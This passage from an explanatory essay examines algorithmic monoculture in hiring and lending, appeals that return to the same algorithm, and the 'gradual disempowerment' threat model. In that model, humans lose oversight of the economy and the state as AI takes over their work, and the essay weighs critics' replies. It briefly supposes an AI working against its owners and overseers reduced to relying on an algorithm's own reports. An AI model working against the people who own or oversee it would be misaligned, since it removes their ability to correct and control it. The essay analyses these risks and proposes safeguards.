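| Both use human evaluators | 44 and 44 | 88 |
| One uses the algorithm | 50.5 with the algorithm, 40.5 without | 91 |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5 and 42.5 | 85 |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor uses human evaluators, switching raises the firm's result from 44 to 50.5. If the competitor uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 40.5 to 42.5. So both switch, and each ends up with 42.5, less than the 44 it had when both used human evaluators.

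The result depends on how much better the algorithm is than people. If it ranked the strong applicant first more than 76% of the time, two firms using it would do better than two firms using people. The loss may also be modest. In the example, the firms lose 6 of the 91 strong hires they could have made. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, though it leaves the question open for others.

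A small average loss can still be spread very unequally, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether monoculture makes the same people lose out everywhere. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them, making 300 wrongful refusals in total. If the banks' mistakes are independent, about one person is refused by all three. If the banks use the same algorithm, all 300 refusals fall on the same 100 people, who can't borrow from any of the three. Real cases will usually fall between these extremes, since people share misunderstandings too, as the triage nurses seem to have done, and banks using different products may unknowingly rely on the same AI model.

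One bank can't fix this by delegating a little less, and as the hiring example shows, it may lose by acting alone. A regulator could track how many banks depend on the same model and require some variety. Organisations can also make sure an appeal gets an independent decision. The office's algorithm got 35 type A cases wrong, and staff who had not seen its answers got all 35 right. Appeals to the same algorithm would correct none of these errors, while appeals to staff could correct all of them, though staff would also overturn some right decisions.

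### Many reasonable handovers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the argument much further. They warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI suddenly seizing power. All three serve people partly because they depend on people's work and judgement. As AI replaces that work and judgement, governments and companies have less need to respond to what people want, and votes and purchases may count for less. A loss in one area can speed up losses in the others.

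Separate decisions to delegate could add up. Suppose the benefits office uses an algorithm to decide claims, the appeals tribunal uses one to decide appeals, and the ministry uses one to write its reports on whether the system is working. Each algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces, so each handover passes a case-by-case comparison. But no official now meets a family that has wrongly lost its income, and a minister who wanted to change the rules would have to rely on the algorithm's reports.

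Competition could push in the same direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone because the teams are more efficient, even if what they produce fits human values less well. It also notes that deferring to AI isn't a problem in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the aims and the rules. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

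Critics doubt that things would go that far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the capital and could have AI invest it for them. Power might well end up with a few owners and officials, but it is hard to see why they would give it up unless the AI was working against them. The essay also argues that handing over decisions should not be treated as a loss, because refusing could be a grave mistake if an AI reliably pursues what people want and is more competent than they are. Because the process is gradual, people could also respond to problems as they appeared.

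One answer to the point about ownership is that formal rights don't always bring control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch has little say in how the government spends it. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, so people who lived only on their investments would rely heavily on a state that no longer needed their work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the gradual scenarios show societies sliding into catastrophe without organised opposition. They describe feedback that makes each loss worse but none that slows it down. History suggests that people would fight back, possibly through serious social conflict. California's freeway ban on Waymo and the Utah medical board's call to suspend Doctronic's pilot are small examples of this.

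The critics are right that the outcome isn't inevitable. But responding later works only if people can still see what is going wrong and take the work back, and the Utah board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In the benefits example, a government could allow all three handovers and still guard against this by having each body work without its algorithm for a week every year, and letting the next body delegate only if the staff had managed.
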